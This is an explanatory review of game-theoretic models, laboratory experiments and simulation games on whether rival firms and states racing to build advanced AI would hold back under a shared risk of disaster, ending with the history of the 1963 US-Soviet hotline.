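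| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

When each firm can see what the other is doing, the same condition makes pacing an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Ruling out racing requires a stricter condition, λ > (1 − g)α, with a threshold of 0.15 in this example. At a hazard of 0.08, each firm would earn more if both paced, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

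The gap between the two conditions exists because the more capable firm determines the danger. A firm can therefore reduce the hazard by slowing down only if it is ahead of a racing rival, not level with it. While it slows down, it gives up the growth from its own progress, (1 − g)α, and its rival catches up. Against a determined racer, it will slow down only if the hazard is larger than that growth. When rivals do each other more harm (a higher β), joint racing is worth less to both, so they have more reason to agree on pacing. But the condition for ruling out a race does not change, so the outcome depends on trust over a wider range when the rivalry is more hostile.

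When safety research is faster, restraint requires less sacrifice. With g at 0.8, the two thresholds fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.08 would be enough to rule out racing. If two equally advanced firms in the original example are already above the threshold, a joint pause is worthwhile only if safety research can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing, because they would lose growth during a pause and still be exposed to the hazard.

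If a firm hides its progress and its rival discovers this only after a lag of L years, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never recover by racing in response. In the example, a hazard of 0.08 sustains pacing only if the lag is at most about 3.1 years, and a hazard of 0.06 only if it is at most about one year. A hazard that meets the stricter condition sustains pacing regardless of the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag.

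In this model, a firm that falls behind earns less, but its rival never gains the power to shut it down, so the value of a lead rises only gradually with its size. A state that feared permanent subordination might value even a small lead much more highly. On the other hand, the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster, and a government that also counted its citizens' lives would have more reason to pace itself.

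### What the rivals believe and can see

Despite their differences, the models all predict that restraint is most likely when rivals consider the danger large, the prize for winning limited and each other's conduct visible. Each state acts on the danger it perceives, but Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share one estimate of the risk. Their coordination game could disappear if only one government believed in the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government would give up a lead to reduce the risk.

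Analysts disagree about how much a state would gain by winning the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They contrast these fears with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence, and with the view that espionage would soon erase any lead. If the sceptics are right, a state has less to fear from a rival that finishes first, and restraint becomes easier. That would remove one premise of *The Manhattan Trap*, but only by also weakening the reason to race.

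How quickly rivals can see each other's behaviour affects whether they can stop in time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, so it wants to know that its rival will follow. When information is very unreliable, news that one firm has decided to stop arrives too late for the other to respond, and racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. This is the only stable outcome if each firm has little confidence that its rival is rational.

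Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that rivals could detect a superintelligence project from outside, because it would need enormous data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite image might therefore show that a rival is training a very large system, but not how capable the system is or how carefully its builders are testing it.

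## When does shared disaster risk leave a race unchanged or speed it up?

Seeing each other's progress helps two states that would both rather hold back. In other races, this visibility adds to the danger, because a state that finds its rival close behind has more reason to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early model of this problem in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

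### Skill, safety and what rivals know

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

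Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader's is higher by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Winning is then worth at most s − 0.2 to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore undercut the leader if s is above 0.2/e. With e at 1, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to prevent this, and accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With e at 0.5, a level of 0.4 is low enough. The leader can be completely safe only if its lead in skill is at least as large as e.

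The overall probability of disaster also depends on what the teams know. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

| Probability of disaster | Neither knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| µ = 1.5, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| µ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know even its own skill can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. With private information, a team knows only its own skill and takes large risks when that skill is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. With open information, both teams know both skill levels, and the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. Open information therefore doubles the risk in the bottom row, where skill varies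 most. When enmity is lower, though, teams need to be much closer in skill before they cut corners, and open information can be slightly safer than private information.

The cost of a disaster enters this model through e. If a disaster becomes worse while losing the race stays equally bad, losing looks better by comparison and e falls. With the payoffs from the two-state example, where winning is worth +10 and losing −10, e equals 20/(10 + D), which is 1 when D is 10 and 0.5 when D is 30. A worse disaster makes the teams more careful, whatever they know about each other, because a team's own care affects the probability of disaster if it wins.

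In this model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In their main simulation, with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, open information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and open information helps by showing weak states that they are too far behind to compete.

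The missile race of the late 1950s is an example of the harm secrecy can do. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 to its 40. Openness can also speed up a race, as when the public success of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to hurry an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. In both cases a government rushed because it believed it was behind, although the United States kept building missiles long after it knew it was ahead and had built more than 1,000 by 1965. The cases are weaker evidence about safety, because the number of missiles a state builds is a poor measure of how carefully it handles them.

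Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster too. If both states contribute equally to the danger, e is 0.9 and neither knows its skill, each chooses up to 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's care matters. This is because half of the benefit of a state's care comes only if it loses the race, when it has little left to protect. The result differs from the two-state example, where a dangerous second racer gave each side a reason to hold back, because the second racer's risk there was added to the first's, while here the two states divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

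### When a laggard cuts corners

In the models so far, each competitor makes a single choice of how careful to be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, instead models states that learn over time and choose when to deploy. A state that has partly mastered a technology can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a shared disaster −1, with e below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

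A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows when it will gamble. Suppose enmity, e, is 0.8 and the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Deploying now has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 39 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Waiting is worth −0.8 and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.5 × 0.8, or −0.51, so the laggard deploys. If e were 0.2, waiting would be worth −0.2 and deploying −0.21, so the laggard would accept defeat. It would also accept defeat with e at 0.8 if its technology were so poor that it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning.

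A laggard that catches up can build a version that is as capable as its old one but that it understands much better, cutting the chance of disaster from 11 per cent to perhaps 1 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find that closing the gap therefore lowers the shared risk if enmity is high and the laggard was already capable enough to gamble. They compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, closing the gap raises the risk, because a state that had given up now starts to compete.

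The leader in this model may respond to a reckless laggard by deploying a riskier version itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the shared danger speeds up the race because the leader wants to avoid the disaster. The leader loses this motive when Stafford and colleagues change the model so that accidents harm only the state responsible.

Safety research can backfire in the same model. In one numerical example, e is 0.3 and the leader is one step ahead. When a state's most powerful version has slightly more than a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard does not deploy. If safety research lowers that chance to slightly below 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall risk rises. A larger improvement in safety would still reduce the risk, as would any improvement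 if the states were already deploying their most dangerous versions.

Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may work better than having other countries help a capable laggard catch up or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. The result might seem to support either kind of help, but an outsider would need to know quite precisely how capable the laggard was, since helping a weak one could make it reckless. The result also assumes that states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available to them, and real rivals may not.

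### How the cost of disaster can cancel out

A worse disaster makes states more careful in both of these families of models, at least if everything else stays the same. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026, has the opposite result. It starts with a race that is already under way, in which two states are able to deploy AGI and one of them will do so first. V is the value of a safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second, and π is the probability that the system is safe. If it isn't, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

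- The leader gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The follower gets SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. A state deciding whether to lead or follow subtracts one payoff from the other, and the term disappears:

leader's payoff − follower's payoff = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

So it is better to lead whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], which Tan calls the preemption threshold. This threshold does not depend on D. D does affect whether deploying is worthwhile in its own right, because the leader's payoff is positive only when V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

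Suppose that deployment costs 1, the follower gets no share and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The last column in this table shows the value at which deployment would benefit the two states taken together, counting the harm to both.

| Disaster cost | Better to lead than to follow | Worthwhile for the leader | Worthwhile for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 20 | V above 1.25 | V above 6.25 | V above 11.25 |
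| D = 100 | V above 1.25 | V above 26.25 | V above 51.25 |

If V is 3 and D is 20, the leader expects −2.6 and the follower −4. If D is 100, they expect −18.6 and −20. In both cases a state does 1.4 better by deploying first, although deployment leaves it worse off than if AGI had never existed. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". The region widens as D grows, because the second threshold rises while the first stays fixed.

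Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that decides against a first strike normally survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. Deciding against deploying AGI gives a state no such protection if its rival deploys. For the same reason, he expects a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to do little to slow the race. It might convince both governments that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the decision.

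This result depends on the harm being shared. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which only the developers who took the risk are harmed by a disaster, and they lose all their gains. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed in a short race, developers tend to become reckless when the chance of disaster is below 83 per cent and careful when it is above. That threshold is very high, but a large enough danger does deter them.

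Tan proposes to restore some deterrence by making the deploying side post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed an AGI that independent inspectors had not certified. The bond would have to equal 2D to align the decision with both sides' interests, and he accepts that no company or state could pay that much. Two rival states would also have no higher authority to hold the money.

His other proposal is to share the prize. With D at 20, giving the follower 44 per cent of the value would raise the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 11.25. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a profit-sharing pledge to the model by Armstrong and colleagues and find a similar benefit. If the winner gives away half its prize to causes that every team values as much as its own success, enmity falls by half. The leader whose skill advantage was 0.2 could then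 raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break the pledge. That problem would be worse between states than between firms subject to the same courts.

### What the cancellation depends on

Tan's follower payoff assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. Suppose instead that the rival also holds back with probability h, in which case both get 0. If the follower's share is still zero, the threshold for deploying becomes [I + h(1 − π)D]/π.

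| Probability that the rival holds back | Threshold at D = 20 | Threshold at D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| 100% | 6.25 | 26.25 |

D cancels out exactly only in the top row. Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back makes the threshold depend on D, and the effect is strong when D is large. For a system worth 3, when D is 20, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 35 per cent likely to hold back. When D is 100, it should wait if it thinks the likelihood is more than 7 per cent.

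The suicide region is a stag hunt if both states can hold back. At V = 3 and D = 20, a state gets 0 if neither deploys, −2.6 if it deploys first and −4 if its rival does. It does best to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival is about to. Tan shows that the region widens as D grows. This implies, though he doesn't put it this way, that two states that trusted each other would have no reason to deploy over a wider range of values. Whether a larger disaster is good or bad news therefore depends on whether they can establish that trust.

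Tan says the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which mutual restraint can be stable, describes the decision before a race begins, while his own describes what happens once it has begun. That distinction is reasonable, but a race can be under way for years before either side is able to deploy. Tan says that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was a long way from deployment, the leader could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worthwhile. He expects the pressure to return near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

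The model also assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys. But Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, and a rival that deployed later would have had more time. Suppose the state could either deploy an 80 per cent safe system now or wait, in which case the rival would deploy an 85 per cent safe one. Even if the rival were certain to deploy, the state's threshold for deploying would be 2.5 with D at 20 and 7.5 with D at 100. Waiting would still lose the state the race, but it would make a disaster less likely.

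These models give different results because they use different assumptions about how much risk a second project adds. Tan's model and the model by Abraham and colleagues set this added risk to zero, so the size of the disaster has no effect once a rival is racing. In the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford and their co-authors, a state or team that is likely to win can reduce the danger by being more careful, so a worse disaster gives it a reason to take more care. A warning shot could therefore slow a race even where Tan's model predicts it would not, if it taught governments that a second project adds to the danger, or if each government expected the other to be frightened into holding back.

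### The belief that one's own side is safer

So far, each state has thought its rival as competent as itself. A government may instead believe that its own scientists are more careful, in which case the common danger becomes a reason to deploy first. Tan adds this belief to his model by giving the two sides different probabilities of safety. With no share for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

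π(self)V − I + D[π(self) − π(rival)].

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the disaster cost D multiplied by the difference in safety. A state that thinks its own system is safer therefore has more reason to deploy first the more it fears disaster. If D is 20 and the state thinks its system would be 80 per cent safe and its rival's 75 per cent, the premium is 1. That exactly covers the cost of deployment, so the preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to zero. If D is 100, the premium is 5, and the state would accept a deployment cost of up to 5 to go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

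Both governments may hold this belief. If each thinks that its own system would be 80 per cent safe and the other's 75 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, but both thresholds fall to zero. Sharing more evidence about how bad a disaster would be only increases both premiums. Evidence about the difference in safety would help, but each side has reasons to keep the details of its systems secret. If they remain secret, the side that most overrates its own care is likely to move first. Tan relates this to what Nick Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse, in which several well-meaning actors can each take a risky step alone and the most optimistic one takes it.

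A state that rushes to deploy before a less careful rival can also end up with the more dangerous system. If the state's system would be 80 per cent safe on its planned date and the rival's would be 75 per cent safe, the learning curve that Tan assumes implies that cutting research time by only 14 per cent would erase the state's safety advantage. Any larger cut would make its system more dangerous than the rival's.

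Even a government that is right about the difference in risk needs to be fairly sure that its rival will deploy. In this example, deploying first creates a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Waiting creates a 25 per cent risk, but only if the rival deploys. So if the rival is less than 80 per cent likely to deploy, waiting is less dangerous. The government might still deploy to win, but it could not truthfully claim to be making a disaster less likely.

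### Should the more careful side keep a lead?

A state that is ahead can use its lead for testing instead of deploying early. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this when both sides know their relative positions. With enmity at 1, increasing the leader's skill advantage from 0.2 to 0.8 lets it raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead over China partly on safety grounds in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

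Tan finds similar reasoning among the heads of AI companies. He reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that his company had to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, that Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to badly aligned competitors, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI described American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan cites no source for these summaries, but they show how several competitors can each claim to be the safer one. Altman's argument, as Tan reports it, is also partly about who should hold power, not just who is less likely to lose control of an AI system.

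The case for a lead depends on the leader using it to improve safety. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Fear of a German bomb helped start the project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb first. By then there were other reasons to continue, and a state that is ahead in AI may likewise have commercial and military reasons to keep moving quickly.

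In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a lead is safest when the laggard has no realistic chance of winning. If a hostile laggard still has some chance, the lead can provoke the gamble it was meant to prevent, and the leader may then take more risks to finish first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a range of cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. This is the spiral model applied to safety. A government that seeks a lead so that it can be careful builds the same data centres and restricts the same exports as one that seeks a lead to dominate. Its rival has to judge which kind of government it faces. If the technology would give the winner lasting power over the loser, a promise to use the lead for testing does little to reassure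 that rival.

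## Do people cooperate under a common danger in experiments and simulation games?

The models of technology races assume that each side correctly works out its best choice. In experiments, the choices are made by real people, usually students playing for small sums. Most experiments on shared disasters concern climate change, where countries face a common danger but are not racing each other. Experiments on AI races are newer and much rarer.

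### Paying to avoid a shared loss

A widely used design comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Groups of six had ten rounds to collect €120 and knew they might lose their savings if they failed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the rules. Each player started with €40 and contributed €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, players kept the money they had not contributed, and the collected money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

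An equal share of the target was €20 each. The middle columns show what a player could expect to take home.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of disaster was 10 per cent, the players were right not to pay, because the expected loss was smaller than the cost of prevention. At 50 per cent, the two were equal. Prevention was clearly worth the money only at 90 per cent. Half of the groups still failed at that level, where the game was a kind of stag hunt, since a player's €20 was wasted unless the others paid too.

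According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail. If each player in a group paid €19, the fund would be €6 short, and at the 90 per cent risk each could expect to keep only €2.10, less than if they had all paid nothing.

Talking helps to some extent. In a similar game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found better results when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages kept willing players from giving up when the group fell behind, but had no effect on players who were determined to let others pay.

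### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to do to prevent disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that players still cooperate when they don't know how bad a disaster would be, but that cooperation collapses when they don't know how much they must do to prevent it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they measured how uncertain players must be about the required effort before cooperation collapses.

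In one experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

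An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Once the pool is inside a range w chips wide, one more chip lowers the probability of disaster by 1/w, which is worth 15/w to the buyer. A selfish player will therefore help to reach the top of the range only if

15/w ≥ 0.95,

or if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. The table compares this prediction with what the students did.

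| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six other groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. In the bottom three rows, only one group had any chance, and it was 7 per cent. Yet the disaster was worth preventing in every row. Even with the widest range, an extra chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the ten players together, but its buyer received only a tenth of that benefit.

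Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the 150th chip still saves each player €15 on average, so nobody wants to withhold it. When the threshold is unknown, each chip has only a small chance of preventing that loss, so no single chip seems worth its price.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing assumes that firms can tell where the safety threshold is. If the threshold could lie almost anywhere, another month of testing lowers the risk only slightly, while a month's delay has a definite downside. A government can then fear the disaster and still decide that each further precaution is not worth it.

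A large enough loss can make cooperation worthwhile even when people don't know the threshold. With the 100-chip range, the formula would favour cooperation if the loss were at least €95 instead of €15. Governments that regarded loss of control as ruinous might therefore hold back without knowing where the threshold was. But they would have to believe in a loss that large before it happened, whereas the students knew their loss was real.

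Better forecasting may also make little difference until it is very accurate. When the range shrank from 100 chips to 20, pledges became more reliable, but every group still suffered the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg add that warning signs of a climate threshold can be false alarms or arrive too late to act on. Rivals face a further difficulty because people tend to discount an adversary's proposals.

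Some students still contributed. With the widest range, most gave either nothing or ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, and only two of the hundred gave all twenty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. So a vague common danger may lead rivals to take precautions that require little sacrifice, but not to slow down.

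Two governments have one advantage over ten students, because each would bear about half of the harm and its own interest is therefore closer to the joint interest. Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation falls as groups get larger. But a student who bought a chip lost only its price, while a state that slows down may also lose the race to its rival.

### Adding a race

There is little evidence on how rivals behave when they also share a risk. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that outside shocks, such as extreme weather, reduced cooperation in every study it cites except one. In that study, two groups faced each other in a social dilemma, and uncertainty made them cooperate more. This is the case most like two rival states, but a single study is weak evidence.

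Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race directly in their preprint, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players acted as rival technology companies in a game completed by 340 people recruited online. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner who had taken unsafe steps could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

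Players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60, but they were not. At 90 per cent, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always chose the safe one. Some risk-taking still made sense, because one unsafe step in a nine-round race carried only a 10 per cent risk and was enough to beat a rival who took none, but most players took far more than one.

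The rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the level of risk did. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. This may be a small spiral, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for such patterns only after their predictions had failed. The effect is also much smaller, and falls just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

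The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, the one further behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe choice, but this result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

The experiment also left out the common danger. A setback hurt only the winner, so a rival's recklessness could hurt a player only by making that player lose. If a rival's unsafe steps could have ruined them both, players might have slowed down or taken unsafe steps too, depending partly on how much risk those steps added.

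### From students to governments

The success rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often governments would cooperate. A student who misjudges a game loses only a few euros, while a government has advisers, a long history with its rival and a public to answer to, which could make it either more careful or more stubborn. Differences between versions of the same game are better evidence, because they follow from incentives that governments also face. The best example is the collapse of cooperation as the threshold became less certain, since Barrett and Dannenberg predicted roughly where it would happen.

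Students also had it easier in some ways, with a clear goal, simple rules and no doubt about whether the danger was real. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski tried to make the game more like diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. As the title indicates, extortion succeeded, which in such a game means giving less than one's share and leaving others to make up the difference.

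Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but are meant to be closer to real decisions. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, has four teams: the United States, China and a technology company from each country. Every turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The goal is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

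*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and elsewhere. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common, and in at least ten games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Almost all the groups must already have believed that AI might be dangerous.

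Despite the common danger, the companies almost always competed to advance as fast as possible when research was public, and in most games the two states backed their own companies. States raced each other directly in a large minority of games. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity secretly broke the agreement.

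In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Some groups paused earlier, before the technology was ready, and those games tended to end better. This fits Tan's argument that restraint is much harder once deployment is close.

These frequencies are rough because they come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They deliberately made progress in the game fast and gave teams conditions for winning. After an agreement, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply or defect, which may have given some players the idea of defecting. A team near the end of the game also had little future to protect by waiting, whereas a real government would have to live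 with the result.

Most players were also from Europe or the United States and felt less at ease playing Chinese leaders. They generally portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but that is evidence of what Western participants imagine. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The games are more useful for showing how informed people reason when they have to defend a position under pressure.

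That reasoning was often about domination, even among players who worried about accidents. Many races ended with several teams reaching the most advanced AI on the same turn and rolling dice to see whether their systems were safe. In quite a few others, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying, usually with cyberattacks but sometimes with troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall games in which strong safety work came to nothing because the losing side started a conflict to keep its rival's values from becoming permanent. They came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement that each state would keep its own system of government whoever finished first, but found no ready way to guarantee it.

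## What did the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement achieve?

From 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union made a series of agreements to keep a mistake from starting a nuclear war, though they never guaranteed each other's system of government. The mistakes they had in mind included a false warning of attack, an officer launching a missile without orders, and a message that arrived too late or was misread. The 1963 hotline let their leaders exchange messages directly. In the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, each government promised to warn the other about certain accidents and missile launches.

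### How fear of attack can multiply

A false alarm is much more dangerous if each side already suspects the other of planning to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such suspicions could feed on each other between two rational players who understood their predicament. Two states may both prefer peace, and each may consider attacking only because the other might. Each then knows that the other is considering it, which is a further reason to attack.

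An example with invented numbers shows one way it could. Suppose that a state loses 60 if it strikes first, 100 if it waits and its rival strikes, and nothing if neither strikes. It should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. Its warning system detects 90 per cent of real attacks, but has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm in a crisis without an attack. Whether the state should strike after an alarm then depends on how likely it thought an attack was beforehand.

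| Estimated chance of attack before the alarm | Estimated chance after the alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | Wait |
| 2% | 65% | Strike |
| 5% | 83% | Strike |

Now suppose a calm state initially puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent and its nervous rival puts it at 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the calm state would wait after an alarm. But it knows that its rival would strike after a false alarm, which adds about one percentage point to the chance of an attack. That raises the calm state's estimate to 2 per cent, so it would strike after an alarm too, which gives the nervous state more reason to fear an attack.

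Better-protected weapons can stop this. If a state that waits would lose only 70 in an attack, it should strike first only when an attack is more than 86 per cent likely, so at 2 per cent it would wait. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 essay on wars that begin by accident or provocation, Schelling thought a force that could survive an attack was perhaps the most important safeguard.

A rival's bare denial that it is attacking should leave a state about as worried as before, because an attacker would say the same thing. A message helps more if the state can check it, for instance by comparing a radar track with the time and direction of a test that the rival announced the day before.

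### The hotline and its first crisis

In October 1962 Washington and Moscow had no quick way to send each other even a simple denial. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which offered a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. Before he answered it, Moscow broadcast a tougher message demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers could not tell which message represented Soviet policy. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled in his memoirs that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he had Radio Moscow broadcast his reply so that Kennedy would hear it sooner.

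Both governments had proposed better communications before the crisis, but according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet Union would not separate its proposal from a larger disarmament programme. On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a list of measures, including direct links between major capitals, that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union agreed to take up the link separately, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963.

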